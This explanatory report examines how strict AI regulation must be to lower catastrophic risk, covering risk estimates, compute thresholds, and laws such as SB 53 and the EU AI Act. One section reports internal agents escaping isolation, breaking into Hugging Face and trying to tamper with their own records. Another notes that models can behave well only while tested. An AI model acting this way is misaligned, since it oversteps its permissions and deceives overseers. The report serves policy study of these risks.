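# How strict AI rules must be to reduce catastrophic risk, and whether countries must act together

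## Catastrophic risk, strictness and computing power

Government rules to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence could range from requiring companies to publish their safety plans to banning the training of more capable models worldwide. Policymakers choosing among them need to know how much a given rule lowers the chance of catastrophe, and whether it still does so if other countries do not adopt it.

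Much of the debate in 2026 concerned "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest capability yet reached) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published an essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Nobody can bring AI's risks to zero, he wrote, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small." Most of those choices fall to companies and to American lawmakers, for whom he sketched five principles of legislation. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

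A day later, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will advance, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China, meaning the time China would need to reach present American capability, is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks domestic rules would be enough, because Amodei rarely mentions coordination with other countries, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright.

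Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much time is needed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough to learn, with high confidence, how to make superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) do what people intend. He offers "many years" as his group's opinion. Both figures are judgements that neither man derives, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful view more than he argues for it.

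### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a far lower threshold, defining it as the risk that a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be hundreds of times California's damage threshold, but it could still fall short of a catastrophe as defined here.

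Harm on that scale could come from misuse, where people use AI to do deliberate damage, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such harm could also come from loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. People call the extreme case AI takeover.

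An early, small-scale example of lost control occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident hurt nobody and cost little, but it matters for the design of rules because the agents were running inside the company. Rules about who may buy or use a released model can reduce misuse, but they do not cover a system that goes wrong before release.

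### How AI research could speed itself up

AI companies already use AI to build AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. If this goes further, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a chain in which each system creates the next, and uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even when the gains quickly fizzle out.

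In the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce by taking over research tasks. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI systems in one set of research tests produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes AI that matches top experts and costs no more to run than today's. Today's AI does not yet match them, as GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

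Adding researchers does not necessarily speed up progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, which is roughly the percentage growth in software quality that 1% growth in research labour can sustain. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in step with software quality, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Chan and colleagues use earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The averages of those estimates imply that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as today.

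That calculation assumes nothing gets in the way, but several things might. Two of the three ranges around *r* extend below 1. The data come from years when companies were also adding chips rapidly, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on the added chips. The model also leaves out tasks that AI cannot yet do, the chips needed for experiments, and the time taken by training runs, which can last three months or more.

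Still, the worry for safety does not depend on the exact multiple. Suppose researchers need one year to learn how to detect a certain kind of deception in a model. At today's pace, capabilities advance by a year's worth while they work. At ten times the pace, capabilities advance by what would now take a decade, and the method may not apply to the models that exist when it is ready. AI could speed up safety research too, but Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AIs do most of that research, it still matters how much time they have. Some protections are also hard to speed up. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, and a vaccine, which people must manufacture, distribute and inject one recipient at a time.

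### What makes a rule strict

Stringency is how much a rule changes what developers do. It depends on the rule's scope (whom and what it covers), demand (what they must do), enforcement (how violations are detected and what the consequences are) and duration (how long it applies). For example, a hypothetical rule might require any AI company with annual revenue above $500 million to let an outside auditor test each new model for 30 days before releasing it. Lawmakers could weaken or strengthen each of the four parts of this rule separately.

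| Part of the rule | A weaker version | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only models sold to the general public | Also models that the company uses only internally |
| Demand | The company tests the model itself and publishes a summary | The company may not release the model until the auditor judges it safe |
| Enforcement | A small fine if a breach comes to light | Auditors work inside the company, and a regulator can shut a model down |
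| Duration | The rule lapses after two years | The rule stands until lawmakers repeal it |

Strength in one part of a rule rarely makes up for weakness in another. A requirement to prove safety achieves little if the fine for ignoring it is smaller than the profit from a month of early sales. A mandatory wait before release, even if perfectly enforced, does nothing about a model used only for internal research. A strong rule that lapses after two years doesn't help if AI can do most AI research by the third. Stronger enforcement also carries a danger, because poorly drafted powers could let a government slow every company except one it favours, as Chan and colleagues warn.

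### Two ways a rule can lower the risk

A rule can make AI systems safer at a given level of capability, for instance by requiring better safeguards against requests about weapons, closer monitoring, or tighter security against theft. It can also give safety work more time before the next level of capability arrives. Carlsmith calls these "safety progress" and "capability restraint". He also lists the ability to evaluate how dangerous the next step would be. Without that ability, a government would struggle to know how much safety progress or capability restraint it needs.

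Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that a government could slow frontier AI development without imposing a heavy safety standard, and that someone could want strict standards without wanting AI to advance more slowly. A rule can also both impose a safety standard and slow development, as when a company must hold a model back until it has fixed a fault. Such a rule creates a timing problem, which Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, likens to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge.

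Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that to slow AI development, a rule must either reduce an input, such as labour or computing power, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. They illustrate this with a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for research that does not advance capabilities. A law that cut the 64% share to 19%, as in their second illustration, would slow the company's AI development, but a law that only made it publish the breakdown would not.

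Extra time also has to be used well. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how capable AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a lot about this from current models, he says. If he is right, a month of delay is more useful now than it was then.

### Why regulators look to chips

Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. California's law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take a machine performing a trillion operations a second about three million years. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that later modifications of the model count towards the total.

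A compute threshold can cover a start-up with rich investors and no revenue, which could escape the invented rule above. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out a fuller argument for regulating compute. People can easily copy data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, as well as finished models, but chips are physical objects. Training a large model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can also refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, and inspectors can count them.

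Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory, at about 90%, and one firm's share of finished AI accelerators at 86%. With so few manufacturers, governments could track new chips from the factory onwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) accordingly treats this concentration as an asset that governments should protect, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment.

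Compute is still an imperfect basis for regulation. Better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. If that held for three years, a developer could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, far below California's threshold. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some small, specialised models could be dangerous without using much compute. Regulators who count a data centre's chips can also tell how much computing it can do, but little about what the computing is for. *The Closing Window* says governments would need ways to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model) in order to restrict training while permitting safe uses.

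### From disclosure to a halt

The main proposals fall into a rough order of strictness, and each could apply in one country or in many:

- Disclosure, testing and liability: companies report what they are doing, let outsiders test their models and pay for harm they cause.
- Approval: a company may not go ahead with a model until it presents a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is below a stated level.
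- Slowing: a research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to making AI more capable, or a waiting period bars a new model from helping to develop its successors for a set time after training.
- Halt: a training compute limit bans training any model with more than a set number of FLOP, and the strictest versions stop research towards more capable AI as well.

A stricter rule can be easier to enforce. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put a temporary pause first among their four options for the United States because it is relatively simple to enforce. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A limit on risk, with independent assessors judging whether each company stays under it, comes last. They consider it the best system in principle, but it needs the most preparation and leaves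 the most room for government mistakes or abuse.

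## How much risk to accept

Whether a rule reduces catastrophic risk by a meaningful amount depends on how large the risk would be without the rule and how small it needs to become. People who study AI disagree about both. A law that halved the risk might satisfy someone who had put it at 0.2%, but someone who had put it at 50% would still see a 25% chance of catastrophe.

### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and members of the public in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered once for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and once for a world of rapid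 progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures leave out outcomes in which humans permanently lose control but most people survive, so they are probably too low for catastrophic risk in the wider sense.

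Well-known individuals tend to give higher numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios gives no timeframe for these estimates and notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

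The AI Futures Project's worked example is more pessimistic than most. It puts the chance of irreversibly losing control at 75% if companies move at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). The group expects this transition to take 18 months.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can also be high because they define catastrophe loosely. In *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. Their definition of catastrophe included over a million deaths, but also a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is far less severe than human extinction.

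### Why the estimates differ

Definitions and dates explain only part of the spread in estimates. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed about the danger the same question: how likely is AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put it at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, AI experts gave 12% and superforecasters 2.13%, a smaller gap in the same direction. AI experts know the technology better, but they may have chosen the field because it worried them, and superforecasters have the better record on other subjects.

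Much of the gap between estimates of extinction risk could come from multiplying probabilities. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) breaks extinction by AI into three steps: researchers build AI with general abilities beyond those of humans, they fail to align it with human interests, and it then wipes people out. Giving each step an 80% chance puts the risk of extinction at 51%, while giving each step a 20% chance puts it at 0.8%. No experiment available today would settle which estimate is right.

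*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Jones (2025), also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was either 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

Subtracting the effect of a new rule from these figures may count some of the benefit of regulation twice, because some forecasters had already allowed for regulation in their estimates. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before a very large one could happen. The median expert also saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

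### Setting a target

A government could cap the risk at a fixed level, require it to fall by a set percentage from today's level, or use a cost-benefit test. Under a cost-benefit test, it would keep reducing the risk as long as the benefits of each further reduction outweighed the drawbacks.

A proportional cut is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on the baseline. Rosenberg's two groups could both support a tenfold reduction. The remaining risk would be 0.012% by the sceptics' estimate but 2% by the concerned group's, and the concerned group might well want a larger cut.

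If the limit on risk is absolute, the amount of safety research needed depends on how large the risk would be without it. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted monthly risk if nobody had done any safety research. Meeting the limit would require research that halved the risk almost six times. If the risk without safety research were a hundredth as large, the same model would comply without any.

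Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider ceilings on risk more principled than capability thresholds, because a ceiling directly sets how much harm is too much. Capability thresholds, which many AI companies use, describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous. Risk ceilings are harder to apply, since testers can observe what a model does but have to infer how likely it is to cause a disaster. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies that assess their own risks may underestimate them, deliberately or not, to stay below the threshold.

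### Limits for reactors and airliners

Other dangerous industries have used numerical safety targets for decades. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a goal, proposed by the commission's advisory committee in 1980, of no more than one large-scale melting of reactor fuel per 10,000 reactor-years. A hundred reactors that only just met this goal would together have about one such accident a century. The commission later adopted a goal that nearby residents' risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from other accidents. The commission calls these figures "goals", not limits.

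The threshold for airliners is stricter. For failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, the US aviation regulator's threshold is one in a billion per flight-hour, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions at the AI Action Summit.

Participants at the summit doubted that such figures would apply to AI. Frontier systems are new and constantly changing, there are few past accidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system can go wrong in too many ways to list. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

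The history of nuclear regulation offers some support to both sides, because it shows that a regulator can be strict before it can measure risk and that a numerical target can be useful before anyone can prove that a plant meets it. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating how likely a serious accident was at the main type of American reactor. Regulators licensed reactors anyway, by making pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and requiring containment and isolation to protect the public if one occurred. When the advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, it acknowledged that engineering judgement would often be the only basis for a decision, but thought that numbers would still be a useful yardstick for that judgement.

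AI regulators would find it harder than nuclear regulators to develop the measurements. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, while frontier companies replace their models within months. Containment is also a weaker fallback against software that can copy itself. Even for reactors, the committee thought complications such as sabotage and earthquakes would make it difficult to show with high confidence that the fuel-melt frequency was far below one in 10,000.

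None of this is a reason to let AI companies run larger risks than power station operators do. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that society should tolerate much less risk of human extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing. It cites the Citicorp Center in New York, where a 1-in-16 annual chance of collapse was unacceptable. Government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. In AI, developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published their own thresholds.

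### What 1% a month adds up to

Lifland and colleagues offer "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a ceiling that a government might impose on AI companies. If the risk stays at 1% per month, the chance of catastrophe is about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12) and 70% over ten years. To hold the ten-year total to 1%, the monthly ceiling would have to be about 0.008%, roughly 120 times lower.

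| Monthly ceiling | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.0084% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even the yearly risk allowed in the bottom row is ten times the proposed fuel-melt goal for a single reactor, and a fuel melt would not end civilisation. The risk allowed in the top row is more than a thousand times that goal. Gan also treats the example as a limit for each company, so three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 30% a year if their risks were independent.

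The example ceiling of 1% a month looks less lenient next to the AI Futures Project's own baseline of a 75% risk over 18 months, which averages more than 7% a month. Over the same 18 months, the ceiling would reduce the total risk to about 17%. But companies might have to slow down to stay under it, which would lengthen the transition. After eleven and a half years at 1% a month, the total would again be 75%.

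A company could also comply with a monthly ceiling without reducing the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes this danger, which grows with the size of the advance, from the danger of having a given model in the world, which grows with every month of use. Spreading the same advance over more months could bring the monthly risk under the ceiling but would leave the danger of the advance itself unchanged. A ceiling on the total risk of the transition would avoid this problem, but assessors would then have to judge models that do not exist yet. They might also struggle to tell a monthly risk of 0.008% from one of 0.08%.

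### Trading risk for growth

Under a cost-benefit test, the acceptable risk depends on what people gain by taking it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for every year that people use it. In this model, society does best to keep using the AI until

v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, for someone who consumes c. For the average American, v is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by standard estimates and consumption per person is around $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, which is more than 6, so the growth is worth the risk at first. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises, and they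 should stop accepting the risk when v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, the loss is slow, and people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%. Many economists prefer values above 1.

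The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk. Doubling that risk from 1% to 2% lowers g/δ to 5, which is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all, instead of accepting a one-in-three gamble. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Unlimited wealth raises that limit only to 7.1%, but if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29%. Lower mortality has such a large effect because extinction and ordinary mortality are both risks of dying, so people in the model can trade one directly against the other.

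Both models compare using AI with doing without it, and leave out the option of waiting until safety work has lowered the risk, which Jones acknowledges may be better. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of a pause and economic growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that if a planner gives less weight to later years, faster growth now can outweigh extinction even if extinction is eventually certain. Many people would see that as a reason to doubt the weighting.

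### How much to pay for safety

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. If s is the share of national income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption, which corresponds to the $10 million that US agencies typically use. Multiplying them gives spending of 1.8% of GDP.

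The full model gives higher spending figures. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, so passing a cost-benefit test does not make AI safe. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is not worthwhile if the ten-year risk is below about a third of 1%.

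The sums are large because people already pay a lot to avoid small risks of death. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. The baseline does not count benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending far more than they do now to prevent catastrophes, even without considering the distant future.

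The same value of life gives a rough test for regulation. Suppose a rule costs 1% of GDP for ten years. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so the rule would cost $8,500 per person in total. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.085 percentage points. An expensive rule could easily pass that test if the risk is several per cent and the rule removes even a small part of it.

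### What delay costs

Slower AI development could also cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

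That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert forecast a US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Adding ten years to 40 would lower the break-even risk to 20%. The same experts still expected large benefits, including 1.1 million fewer deaths in 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria.

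The 97% also comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, whereas most proposals for slowing AI would delay it by some years. At 170,000 deaths a day, if superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Even on that generous assumption, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's own models, a delay, typically of less than ten years, is often best when the initial risk is substantial, but launching almost at once is best when the risk is low.

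Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, rejects the case for speed even on those terms. He calls it abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he turns 65. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* disputes the surgery comparison because humanity faces no imminent threat to its existence that only superintelligence could remove. Life-expectancy figures cannot settle whether it matters that individuals are dying but the species is not, because that is a moral question.

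### When the probabilities are guesses

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability of doom is "just making a wild guess". Tokson reports that writers at the newsletter AI Snake Oil conclude that governments should not act on such numbers. They argue that the state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to estimate its probability from history.

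Tokson replies that the first principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. On the second point, Tokson argues that each step towards extinction has some precedent, such as AI systems that already pursue the wrong goals, or species that died out after a more capable one arrived. These precedents make an estimate possible but hardly narrow it. For example, humans have driven many species to extinction, but that is weak evidence about whether a company will lose control of a particular model.

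When a new technology carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson favours a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This is a good argument against waiting for exact numbers, but it gives little help in deciding how strict the rules should be. Followed literally, it could justify halting AI over a very small risk. It could also fail to justify any rules if another country might build the dangerous system anyway, because every policy would then have the same worst outcome. Tokson allows that the benefits of AI could still outweigh the harms, and judging that requires rough estimates of both.

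Rough estimates may be enough, because a government often needs to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on. In Jones's spending model, the threshold is about a third of 1% over ten years. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is above that even if the danger is spread over several decades. Rosenberg's sceptics estimate 0.12% by 2100, which is well below it. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 1% by 2030 if AI progress is rapid could be on either side, because a disaster that kills 10% of people is a tenth as dangerous to each person as one that kills everybody.

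## What disclosure, testing and liability rules can achieve

The rules on catastrophic AI risk that were in force or agreed by December 2026 mainly make companies test their models, report serious accidents and explain how they manage the risk. None of them sets a ceiling on that risk. Four matter most to frontier developers: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

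| | Scope | Main demands | Highest penalty | Can the government stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
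| EU AI Act (duties for the largest general-purpose models) | Models on the EU market, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but only on the EU market |
| White House Accord | Six US companies | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None | No |

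### The state laws

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law lets the company decide what to do on each of these points. A company that promises not to release models with a certain ability breaks the law if it releases one anyway, but it can weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

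Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company that could incur it, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could not incur it. If it trained a frontier model, it would have to publish a basic report on release and tell the state about critical incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The first disputes under SB 53 have been about whether a company kept its own promises. In February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group's founder complained to Fortune (2026) that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. In September, according to Forlini (2026),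 the group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. The group would have had much less to check without a published framework.

New York copied most of California's definitions. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the differences, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further reporting rules without waiting for the legislature, and this power may matter more than New York's larger fines. Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

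### The EU AI Act and the White House Accord

The EU AI Act requires more than California's SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. This duty to reduce risk is the biggest difference between the two laws, because a company cannot meet it merely by following a weak plan of its own.

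The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026, although an amendment postponed some other parts of the Act. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but they would not stop an American company from using the same model at home to build the next one.

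The White House Accord applies to what companies do internally, but nobody can enforce it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence", the term in the accord's title, is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight they agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what people intend) during training and after release. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

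In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If an auditor found a model dangerous, the company itself would decide what to do. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

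### How light rules could lower the risk

A rule can lower the risk directly, by changing what a company does with a dangerous model, or indirectly, by showing other people that they need to act. Michael Dickens, a writer who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, has assessed the main light rules. He thinks they are good on the whole but can do little directly about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A company does not learn how to prevent misalignment by having to report on it.

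Requiring developers to publish safety frameworks probably has a small direct effect, since most frontier developers published them before any law required it. But a legal duty makes it harder for a company to quietly drop its framework when competition gets tougher. Dickens calls this a minor gain, and worries that companies might write vaguer promises once a court can hold them to those promises.

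Capability tests can have a larger direct effect. If a test shows that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company can add safeguards before release, and several companies did so in 2025 because they could not rule the danger out. Tests are less reliable for assessing the risk of losing control of a model, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Companies can also train models to pass the tests without making the models safer.

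The timing of reports limits what the tests can prevent. SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. If the company uses a model only internally, it must send the state a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A company could therefore use a model for three months to help build its successor before any official read about the risk, and the official could not order the company to stop.

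Security duties require developers to protect their models from thieves, who could strip out the safeguards or hand the model to a rival. A theft could wipe out much of a country's lead, and with it the time that the leading developers could spend on safety. Dickens thinks security requirements would be very valuable if they worked. But he doubts that today's defences can keep out the most skilled attackers, or that rules strict enough to do so would still count as light regulation. SB 53 requires a company to describe its security practices and follow them, while the EU Act requires adequate protection.

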